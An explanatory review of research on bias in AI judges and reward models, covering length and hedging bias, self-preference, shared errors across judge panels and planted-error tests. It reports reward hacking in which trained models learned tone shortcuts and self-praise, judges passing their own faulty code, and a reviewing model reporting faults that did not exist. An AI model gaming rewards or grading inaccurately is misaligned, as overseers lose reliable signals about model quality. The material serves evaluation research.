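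Fein and colleagues ran checks of this kind on school mathematics, where they could ensure the content stayed correct. They had a model expand correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to a wrong one equally often at either length. The oldest of the five reward models favoured the long version. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalized length and could score a short wrong answer above a long right one. When a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average.

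These are real faults, but they fall short of collapse. Fein and colleagues also found the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated long answers from short ones, and did the same for hedging and for an answer's position in a list. Removing a direction works like this, where *h* is the activation and *p* is a vector of length 1 along the unwanted direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

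Removing these features lowered the reward models' average accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Accuracy should have fallen much further if the models had relied mainly on those features. But the method couldn't isolate a preference for answers that agree with the user, and it probably couldn't isolate a weak tendency to score answers by how closely they match particular models' writing. Most of the tests also used questions with known answers, so they are weaker evidence about stories or policy advice.

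Open-ended work needs the third check, which tracks a model through training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) does this for creative writing and for replies to patients in counselling. It treats a model as having learned to exploit the reward when the reward model's score keeps rising but the score on a separate benchmark falls. This works only if the benchmark is independent of the reward model. An AI judge that shares the reward model's preferences, perhaps for literary nonsense, could keep giving higher scores as the writing got worse.

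Timing can help identify the cause. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates when models start to exploit a grader that works from a list of criteria. In one run on health questions, the model began using a shortcut involving tone at about step 68. In another, at about step 460, the model began to rely on praising its own answers. If the model's answers had already lost their variety by then, self-praise can't have been the cause.

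Jiang and colleagues' ratings would suit the last check. Their correlations show whether a grader ranks answers as people do, but not how differently it scores answers that people like equally. Researchers could pick answers with nearly the same average rating and divide the differences between their reward scores by β. Results near zero would rule out the reward as the cause, and the developer would then have to examine the fine-tuning data or the training algorithm.

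## Do AI judges favour text that resembles their own?

An AI judge shows self-preference when it scores its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Affinity bias is the same error in favour of other models that resemble the judge. Developers can avoid self-preference by picking a judge that isn't one of the models under test, but that judge may still favour models similar to itself. If this bias depends on similarity of style, models that write alike will overrate one another's work and underrate text by people who write differently.

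### Three explanations

Judges may simply favour text they find predictable. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They had eight models judge the same pairs and measured each judge's bias as

P(judge picks its own answer, when people preferred it) − P(judge picks the rival's answer, when people preferred that)

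GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred the competing answer. The difference between these rates gives it a bias score of 0.52. Three of the weaker models had negative scores, meaning they tended to underrate their own answers.

Wataoka and colleagues then compared the judges' choices with the perplexity of each answer. Four of the six models they could test favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did. For a given difference in perplexity, these four chose an answer about as often whether or not they had written it. This suggests that judges favour their own text because it is the most predictable to them. The team couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias.

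In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) propose instead that judges favour their own text because they recognize it. When GPT-4 was shown its own summary of a news article alongside another, it identified its own 73.5 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 examples raised the accuracy of two other models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, above 90 per cent. The better a fine-tuned model recognized its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The team also labelled each summary with its author, then swapped the labels. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own, but the swap made no clear difference on the other set or with Llama 2.

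Recognition means only that a model can tell its own text from others', and Panickssery and colleagues don't claim that a model has any concept of itself. A model might recognise its own text by picking the more predictable one, so recognition and predictability overlap as explanations.

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Wataoka and colleagues' measure can't rule this out, because people sometimes vote for the worse answer. Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 90 per cent of pairs, and that people and an unbiased judge each identify the better answer 90 per cent of the time, independently. Half of the votes for the rival would then be mistakes. The judge would agree with 89 per cent of the votes for GPT-4 but only 50 per cent of the votes for its rival, which gives a score of 0.39 without any bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88 per cent of the pairs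 used to calculate the actual score of 0.52, so quality could explain much of it.

Tasks with checkable answers make it easier to tell whether a judge prefers its own answer because that answer is better. Stronger models favour their own answers more, but *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) attributes much of this to their answers being better, according to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. The 2025 paper also examines cases where the judge's own answer was objectively worse. On one benchmark, 11 judges chose their own answer in 40 to 68 per cent of those cases, averaged over seven rivals. A judge that guessed would do so half the time, so these figures mean little without a comparison.

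### Separating bias from quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare each judge with a gold rating, which is an independent estimate of how good the answers are. Let δ be the quality of the judge's answer minus that of its rival's, and let b be the judge's bias towards its own answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x), and an unbiased judge picks it with probability σ(δ). The measure is the average difference:

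average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

In practice, this measure is the win rate a judge gives itself minus its gold win rate. Qwen2.5-72B underrated itself by 2.2 points against Llama-3.1-70B, since it gave itself 52.3 per cent of the wins and its gold win rate was 54.5 per cent. Llama gave Qwen 50 per cent, so comparing the two judges without the gold rating would have made Qwen appear to favour itself.

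By this measure, the smallest Qwen model had a bias of 41.7 points, while a 14-billion-parameter version had a bias of only 2.1. But a weak judge can look biased because it can't tell good answers from bad ones. If the smallest model deserved 5 per cent of the wins and guessed at random, it would give itself 50 per cent and appear to have a bias of 45 points. Chae and colleagues cite work by Dani Roytburg and colleagues that attributes almost 90 per cent of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which answer is better.

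The gold rating also has a weakness, because three AI models produced it. It agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs. If the three models share a bias, the gold rating will reflect it, and a judge with the same bias will look unbiased.

Not all AI judges favour their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges find pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, then showed the pairs to 20 other models. They counted a choice only if the model picked the same answer in both orders of presentation. They then compared how often each model chose its own answer with a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when it had written neither. Eight models chose their own answers more often than the baseline, nine less often, and three at about the same rate. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1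 per cent of the time against a baseline of 43.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3 per cent of the time against a baseline of 42.2 per cent.

These scores could still partly reflect how much an answer appeals to judges in general. If every judge liked LongCat's answers slightly more than the two quality ratings suggested, LongCat would seem to favour itself. To rule this out, researchers have to compare how different judges rate the same answer.

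### Models that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges also favour other models that resemble them. They measured resemblance by the models' answers to multiple-choice questions, not by their style. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), starts with the chance that two models would agree if each drew an option according to its own probabilities:

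c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

The sum runs over a question's options, *o*. Two accurate models agree often just because both are right, so CAPA allows for the agreement expected from independent models. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has *m* options, this is

c_exp = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (*m* − 1)

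CAPA is the excess agreement as a share of the most there could be:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For example, two independent models that are each right 60 per cent of the time on ten-option questions should agree on 0.36 + 0.16/9, or about 38 per cent of them. If they agree on 55 per cent, their CAPA is 0.17/0.62, or about 0.28. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a higher score means the models make more of the same mistakes.

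The team used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard problems in 14 subjects. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The team calculated CAPA and the models' true accuracy from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

Judges tended to mark more answers right when the model that wrote them was more similar to the judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama had scored higher in the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent to Qwen2.5-7B's 41 per cent.

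Accuracy explains some of that correlation, because capable models resemble capable judges and also deserve higher marks. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all nine were statistically significant. Squaring these figures shows that similarity accounted for about 12 to 42 per cent of the variation in marks that accuracy left unexplained.

This affinity bias can arise from shared mistakes, without any preference for a similar style. A judge that can't see the correct answer has to rely on what it would have answered itself. If it would have said that a reaction releases heat, it will probably pass another model's answer that says so, even when the reaction absorbs heat. Two models that make the same mistakes will overrate each other's answers even if one writes in bullet points and the other in paragraphs. Goel and colleagues suggest that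 similar stylistic preferences may also affect scores, but they didn't measure those preferences.

Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. In a second experiment, small models labelled the training examples for larger ones, in 12 pairings across 15 language tasks. The larger model's accuracy rose more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after the team controlled for the gap in accuracy. The larger models also learned things from the small models' labels that they couldn't learn from correct ones. The small models got some questions right that the larger models got wrong even after training on the correct answers. Larger models trained on the small models' labels instead got 42.2 per cent of those questions right.

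Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both MMLU-Pro and another set of reasoning problems, the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. The trend was stronger in models with post-training, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it. Errors in the answer key might contribute, because capable models that all gave the right answer would be marked as making the same mistake. If the trend is real, a panel of strong judges from rival companies provides fewer independent judgments than it has members.

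These tests used only questions with known answers, and the judges date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how a current judge would treat an essay. They also don't prove that similarity causes higher marks. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less like the judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

### Checklists with right answers

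Many developers now have judges work through a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria, instead of giving an overall score. Pombal, Rei and Martins tested whether this removes self-preference in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). On two of their three benchmarks, a program could check every criterion, such as whether a text avoids commas or a piece of code passes a test. They measured how often a judge passed criteria that an answer had failed. They then divided the judge's rate of such errors on its own answers by its average rate on unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

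On the code benchmark, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5 and about 6 for gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model. The other ten judges ranged from 0.8 to 2.2. On simple instructions, such as the one about commas, only two of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. The third benchmark covered medical conversations and included subjective criteria, so the team used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. GPT-5's ratio there was 1.54, and it gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100. Both Llama models had ratios below 1.

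GPT-5 writes good code, so the bugs that remain may be hard for any judge to find. To control for this, the team considered only tests that both GPT-5 and one comparable rival had failed. As a judge, GPT-5 still passed its own failed code about 5 to 12 times as often as its rival's. A likely reason is that a model that misses a bug while writing a program will also miss it when grading it, which would be a blind spot rather than a preference for a style.

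If familiarity explained all of the bias, the bias should disappear when a judge's own answers and other models' answers are equally predictable. The team tested this with nine judges whose perplexities they could calculate. Among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge, the average ratio was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for simple instructions. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable figures. Perplexity seems unlikely to explain the whole bias for code, although a judge's own text may still have been more predictable than the other text in the same quarter.

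Recognition predicted the bias better in code, where the ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. In medical conversations, however, the ratio was only 1.01 even for answers that judges recognized as their own.

Taking the majority verdict of five judges from different model families cut GPT-5's ratio on code from about 20 to 4. The ratio stayed above 1 partly because the judges made some of the same mistakes. On instructions that every model had failed, the judges agreed more often than chance would predict. The correct verdict was always "fail", so the extra agreement could come only from passing the same bad answers.

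### Judges and writers from four families

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families of open models compare answers from all four families, to separate a judge's bias from an answer's general appeal. They used 194 open-ended requests and showed each pair of answers in both orders, which made 9,312 judgements. The answers from a judge's own family came from a different model, so no judge compared its own answers. The table shows the share of comparisons each family won, with ties counting as half a win.

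| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |

Each model family did better with its own judge than with the others, by about 3 to 8 points. Comparing one judge's ratings of different families would have been misleading, because the families' answers differed in quality. Qwen's were strong and Yi's were weak, so the Qwen judge would have seemed to favour its own family by 16 points and the Yi judge not at all. Controlling for the verdicts on which two human annotators agreed didn't reduce the effect.

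These judges were also unreliable because they chose a different winner in 55.4 per cent of cases when the two answers swapped places. A judge that ignored the order and picked the same answer with a fixed probability *p* each time would reverse itself in 2*p*(1 − *p*) of cases, which is never more than half. Gemma reversed itself in 78.8 per cent, so it must often have followed the order of the answers instead of their content. Awuni and colleagues counted reversals as ties, which removes this error but may also hide some family bias.

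Familiarity fits these results better than it fits the results for code. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When the team added predictability to their statistical model, the effect of sharing a family shrank by 61 per cent. Predictability doesn't necessarily cause 61 per cent of the bias, because an answer can be both predictable to a judge and good by standards that the judge's family learned in training. The team also calculated predictability from only the first 400 characters of each answer.

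### Judging choices instead of prose

Chae and colleagues removed differences in writing style by having models select ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. They gave ten models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events, characters and settings. Each model picked 20 ingredients, and repeated the exercise 30 times. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing who had made them. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple program could identify which model had made one 50.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

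Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than the other judges' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 4.88 against 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After the team adjusted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, judges still favoured their own selections by 0.18 points on average. This fell to 0.003 when the team left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. When the team kept all ten judges but let the size of the bias vary between them, the average was again too small to distinguish from zero, but individual judges differed considerably, so some may still have favoured their own selections.

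Self-preference returned when the team added labels describing a selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Judges scored selections labelled as their own an average of 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them, and all ten judges showed this effect. Six of them both raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's.

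The team found a smaller effect on research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten but lowered its feasibility score. A developer who asks a model to improve "your previous answer" may therefore introduce a bias unrelated to how the answer reads.

### How much of the bias does style carry?

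Chen and colleagues tested the effect of style most directly, by having DeepSeek-V3, which wasn't one of the judges, rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. With an "attractive" style, the bias of the base model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and that of its 70-billion-parameter version from 3.3 to 1.4. With a humorous style, the bias of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points and that of Qwen2.5-72B from 2.0 to 1.2. These reductions of between 30 and 62 per cent suggest that style accounts for a substantial part of the bias but not all of it.

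However, a rewrite can also fix a clumsy answer. If DeepSeek-V3 brought the weaker answers closer to the stronger ones, a judge that was partly guessing would also have moved closer to the gold rating. The team checked whether rewriting preserved the content by plotting the embeddings of one model's answers before and after, but the plot would miss small corrections.

The form of an answer can sway a judge in ways that perplexity doesn't capture. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges compare right and wrong answers to translated exam questions, with one answer in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges leaned towards the English answer. For one judge they examined closely, the correlation between its preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and it still leaned towards English over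 Chinese when the two answers were equally predictable. Awuni and colleagues found that the similarity between a judge's embeddings and a writer's didn't predict the judge's verdicts, but this is weak evidence against an effect of style, because embeddings can miss features such as lists and hedging.

Self-preference disappeared in Chae and colleagues' blind test, which fits the idea that the bias depends on prose, but prose contains more than style. The story ingredients couldn't contain a false fact or a faulty step of reasoning, so the judges had no shared mistakes to overlook. Chae and colleagues consider the result evidence against familiarity, since each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But they didn't measure how predictable the selections were, and the familiarity explanation concerns the wording of a text.

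Style could bias a judge by making a text more predictable to it or by revealing the text's source, as a label would. Neither effect would explain why GPT-5 passes its own faulty code, or why Goel and colleagues' judges gave high marks to models with the same misconceptions. Rewriting those answers in a neutral style would leave the mistakes in place, and the judge would probably still miss them.

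To isolate the effect of style, researchers could rewrite one set of answers in the styles of several model families and have people confirm that the content is unchanged. A judge from each family would then score all the versions without labels. If each judge rated the versions in its own family's style higher than the other judges did, style alone would be causing the bias.

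## Can a shared style hide flaws when AI grades subjective work?

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade an AI-written investor pitch for a Chinese company that tutors schoolchildren. Each judge gave the pitch more than 9 out of 10 and praised features such as its formatting and confident projections. None noticed that China had banned this kind of for-profit tutoring in 2021.

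People who worry about AI grading think cases like this are common. No program can check whether a pitch or a policy memo is good, so an AI judge grades it, relying partly on surface cues such as fluent prose, tidy structure and a confident tone. Developers trained the writing model on ratings that rewarded many of the same cues, so its text has them whether or not the reasoning is sound. The writer and the judge therefore tend to miss the same flaws.

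Parts of this argument have direct support. Fein and colleagues found that reward models marked down correct answers that opened by expressing uncertainty, and OpenAI's goblins show that a model can learn a surface marker from a faulty reward. Goel and colleagues found that models make many of the same mistakes. There is much less evidence that polish makes a judge miss a flaw it would have caught in plainer prose.

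Song and colleagues tried to test this by having each judge list relevant facts about the subject and surface features that might bias its score, then write its own criteria before grading. Claude's score for the pitch fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1's to 3.7, while Gemini still gave it 9.9. Claude and GPT-5.1 now noted that the plan ignored the ban and that its revenue figures didn't add up. Both models could already detect these problems but hadn't checked for them.

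The pitch isn't typical, because it is one of the cases where the judges disagreed most after the change. Overall, the average correlation between the judges' scores fell from 0.64 to 0.43 on one model's answers and from 0.67 to 0.53 on another's. Song and colleagues conclude that the earlier agreement came largely from shared surface cues. But judges who write their own criteria are grading different things, which would lower agreement anyway. Giving them the same five headings restored most of the agreement. Better evidence for the researchers' conclusion is that agreement rose in education and academic writing, where professional standards exist, and fell slightly in literature. They had no human grades, so they can't say which scores were more accurate.

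### Nonsense that scores well

If AI judges reward the look of good writing, they should give high marks to text that only looks well written. Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested this on OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. According to The Star, he started with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain, and asked the models to rate increasingly far-fetched versions out of 10 for literary quality. The models consistently rated near-meaningless versions above plain ones, even with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

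Heilig also added nonsense to arguments he asked the models to evaluate, and it could raise or lower their assessments. This result matters more for grading than the literary scores do, because an argument's strength shouldn't depend on an irrelevant flourish.

In these ratings, the models seem to have responded to signs of literary ambition. A preference for predictable text probably doesn't explain them, since strings of grand, unrelated words are hard to predict. After Heilig published an earlier, similar experiment in August 2025, GPT began to label some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI modified it to recognize them. If so, a later model could pass his original test and still have the weakness.

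Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved in the research, agreed that nonsense can distort a model's judgement but doubted that people are very different, since he expects almost any form of intelligence to have blind spots. A recent literary prize may illustrate his point. In May 2026 a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which human judges had picked from more than 7,800 entries, drew accusations that AI had written it. New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026) criticises the story's comparisons for not making sense on reflection, citing "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". The organisers say they have confirmed statements from all the shortlisted writers that they used no AI. Whoever wrote the story, its win shows a failure by human judges only if the comparisons really are empty, and readers can reasonably disagree about that.

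Haverals and Martin (2026) compared people and models more carefully in *The Human-Authorship Halo*. They took Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a small incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of them. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of two passages better matched a named style. The researchers told one group truthfully who had written each passage, swapped the authors for a second group, and told a third group nothing.

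| What the judges were told about GPT-4's passage | People who chose it | Models that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| An AI wrote it | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| A person wrote it | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The label moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. Shevlin is therefore right that people share this weakness, but it was stronger in the models. Without labels, the models didn't favour the AI's prose, which is evidence against the simple worry that AI graders prefer AI writing. However, the task asked for sonnets, Cockney and dog Latin, so GPT-4 had little chance to write in its usual style.

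A judge that prefers familiar prose could still misgrade ordinary fiction. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the opening of a professional writer's story and compared the writer's next sentence with the model's own continuation. By the model's own probabilities, the writer's sentence was typically two to four times as surprising. A model naturally assigns high probability to its own words, but the gap remained on measures designed to cancel that advantage. The gap was wider for stories from *The New Yorker* than for stories from writing workshops. More surprising text also tended to get higher quality scores, though the benefit tailed off for the most surprising text. A judge that rewards predictability would therefore tend to mark down some of the better writing, but one that simply rewarded surprise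 could give high marks to nonsense like Heilig's.

### What happens when researchers plant errors

Researchers test whether a judge can find a specific flaw by inserting an error into a text and seeing whether the judge reports it or lowers the mark. High marks for bad writing don't measure this ability.

Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, did this with recent models. The text was a model-written project on earthquakes that had received high marks and included code and a short paper. Alexander made seven copies with one error in each, and seven models graded every copy three times against a 26-item rubric. The table shows the average marks out of 100 from all seven graders and from the two that had written the best projects.

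| Planted error | All seven graders | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 92 | 82 |
| Invented data, described as real | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Model leaves out an adjustment the paper claims | 90 | 77 | 77 |
| Wrong main finding in the headline | 92 | 87 | 82 |
| Tests that check nothing | 92 | 88 | 80 |
| Wrong source named for the data | 93 | 90 | 83 |
| Claims cause, but measures association | 93 | 86 | 85 |
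| Broken reference to a table | 95 | 93 | 84 |

Only the invented data had a large effect on the scores. Under the rubric, any project that uses generated data gets zero overall, and six of the seven graders applied that rule. The seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave every copy 100. A wrong main finding, which could mislead every reader of the paper, lowered the score by an average of three marks.

The rubric may be part of the reason, because it spreads its marks over many items. A grader could notice a false headline, say so in its comments and still deduct very little. Someone who sees only the total can't tell whether the grader missed a flaw or noticed it but hardly penalized it.

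Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, counted the errors AI reviewers found instead of the marks they gave. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to ICLR, the machine-learning conference, each of which a careful reader could find from the rest of the paper. Some changed a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results, while others reversed a conclusion. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the papers. They found 12.1 per cent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2 per cent when told to cross-check claims. In the ordinary reviews, neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy fell with depth when the tables showed it rising.

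When the models also received the papers' figures, they gave higher scores but found fewer errors, as if the figures made the work look more thorough. About half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the model hadn't received. The scores were also nearly useless for telling good papers from bad. On text alone, both models gave every group of unaltered papers an average of 7.0 to 7.2 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the clear rejections 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. These models are well behind the current best, so today's judges would probably detect more errors.

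Detection also depends on the type of flaw. For *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted 450 faults in 150 papers on medicine and supply chains and had an AI model evaluate them. In the evaluations it completed, the model found 75 per cent of the absurd insertions but only 50 per cent of the sentences whose meaning the team had reversed. Reversed sentences still read smoothly, so the lower rate fits the idea that good style conceals bad content. But the model also found only half of the spelling errors, which make the writing worse without changing its meaning. When it had too many papers to process, it reported absurdities that weren't in any of them.

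*Beyond Imitation* (2026) likewise reports that AI review systems did poorly at finding contradictions that a model had inserted into papers. Some of these interrupted the flow of the passage, which should have made them easier to spot.

These tests show that AI judges can give good reviews to work with serious errors, but they are weaker evidence that style hides those errors. Alexander and Alharbi didn't change the prose around each error, so their judges might have missed just as many errors in clumsy writing. To test whether style matters, researchers would have to plant the same error in a polished and a plain version of one text and compare how often judges find it.

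Research papers are also easier to check than much subjective work. A judge can catch a false number in an abstract by comparing it with a table a few pages later. Advice to rest an injury for too long may not contradict anything else on the page, so a judge would have to know the subject to spot the error. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often AI judges miss flaws in lesson plans, health advice or policy memos.

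### Would a human expert do better?

Alharbi's human scores came from reviews of the original papers, so they don't show how many of the planted errors people would have found. Comparisons of overall marks are more common, but they don't measure how many errors graders find.

Alexander compared the seven AI graders with teaching assistants on 56 student projects. The AI graders' marks were 6 to 48 points lower out of 100 on average, and correlated with the assistants' marks at 0.46 to 0.74. So AI judges aren't lenient with everyone. The assistants may have been generous to beginners, or the models may have applied the rubric more strictly or marked down prose unlike their own, but the comparison can't separate these explanations.

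In *EuroExec* (2026), a study of decisions that European executives face, DeepSeek v4-Pro's scores correlated more strongly with people's scores than those people's scores did with one another. But the model rated the best answers too high and the worst too low, and its single verdict couldn't reflect the range of human opinion. A correlation over a whole set of answers also depends mostly on large differences in quality, so a judge could rank a hundred memos much as people do and still pass the one with a dangerous mistake.

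People may be as easily misled as Shevlin suggests, but a group of them is less likely to be misled in the same way. An editor who dislikes ornate prose may catch flaws that a colleague who enjoys it would miss, whereas a single AI judge applies the same preferences to every text it grades.

### How much do more judges help?

The usual remedy is a panel of several models. Three judges who each miss a certain flaw 20 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. Now let them share a single verdict half of the time, perhaps because the same polish impresses them all, and judge independently the other half. The chance that all three miss the flaw is

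0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104

or 10.4 per cent. Each judge is exactly as good as before, but the flaw gets past the whole panel 13 times as often.

A panel that decides by majority does worse, because the flaw passes if only two of the three judges miss it. Three independent judges would pass it 10.4 per cent of the time (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence), and judges who share a verdict half the time would pass it 15.2 per cent of the time.

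Researchers have measured how strongly real judges' errors go together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 0.39 for a panel of nine. A standard formula converts a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would supply as much information as *k* real ones:

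effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

By this formula, the ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the nine to about 2.2. In the three-judge example, the correlation equals the share of the time they give a single verdict, so the measured correlations show where real panels might fall.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | All three miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.8% |
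| 0.21 (Hossain and colleagues) | 4.8% |
| 0.39 (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 8.3% |
| 0.5 (the example above) | 10.4% |
| 1 (always the same verdict) | 20% |

Every judge in the nine-judge study was wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. If their errors had been independent, that should have happened on fewer than one of the roughly 1,000 items. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. In up to 28 per cent of their comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only if they ignored the shared errors.

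Shared errors can come from hard items rather than a shared style. Researchers can also count errors only where they know the right answer, so these correlations might be higher or lower for essays. But whatever the cause, a developer who sees several AI judges agree about an essay has less evidence of its quality than if the judges erred independently.

### What can be checked in subjective work

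Calling a task subjective can hide how much of it has a right answer. Whether the tutoring company's pitch would persuade investors was a matter of judgement, but anyone could have looked up the ban and used a spreadsheet to find that the revenue figures didn't match.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's judgement falls into each category. They split a preference for a text, *X*, into four parts:

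P(*X*) = V(*X*) + A(*X*) + T(*X*) + ε(*X*)

V is what a program can verify. A is what people can state as a criterion but no program can check. T is what people agree on but can't put into words, and ε is noise and personal taste. For a scientific paper, V might include whether others can reproduce the experiments, A whether the paper compares its method with suitable alternatives, and T whether the presentation is elegant.

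The team collected 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven fields. These were real decisions, such as which papers a conference accepted, which stories won prizes and which jokes got the most votes. They built three kinds of predictor. The first used only programs, the second added written criteria that a language model scored, and the third was a model trained directly on the texts and people's choices. The improvement from the first to the second measures what people can describe but not verify. The improvement from the second to the third measures what the written criteria leave out.

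Criteria and programs together accounted for at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61 to 85 per cent in humour, creative writing and peer review. The criteria left out more when a community voted than when experts picked winners. Human annotators judged that the criteria fell short when work was novel, surprising or clearly written, since these qualities are hard to specify.

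To make sure the gap wasn't just due to poor criteria, the team used several methods to find criteria and estimated the value of those they had missed. They also removed misleading clues, such as the time of day when someone posted a text, but they don't claim to have proved that the remaining gap is tacit knowledge. They predicted what people chose, which isn't always what was best. For example, a high-scoring pitch could appeal to investors and still be illegal.

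The split suggests that developers and teachers should check the factual parts of a text separately before anyone grades the whole. A lesson plan's activities must fit into the hour and its facts must be right. A policy memo's figures should match its sources, and health advice shouldn't contradict the current guideline. A program can do some of these checks, and a model with access to the sources can do others. A serious failure should block approval, as invented data does in Alexander's rubric, because good prose could make up for the loss of a few marks.

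A general request to be careful isn't enough for such checks. Alharbi's instruction to cross-check nearly doubled detection of the planted errors but still left 78 per cent of them unfound. Parekh and colleagues recommend giving a model only a few documents at a time and mechanically comparing every fault it reports with the source text, because it may report faults that don't exist.

More criteria can also make a grade worse. Spangher and colleagues found that the more weight a predictor gave to written criteria, the less it captured preferences that the criteria left out. Giving more weight to those preferences didn't make it worse at capturing the criteria. A model trained on a checklist for short stories may write stories that satisfy every item but lack what makes readers care about them.

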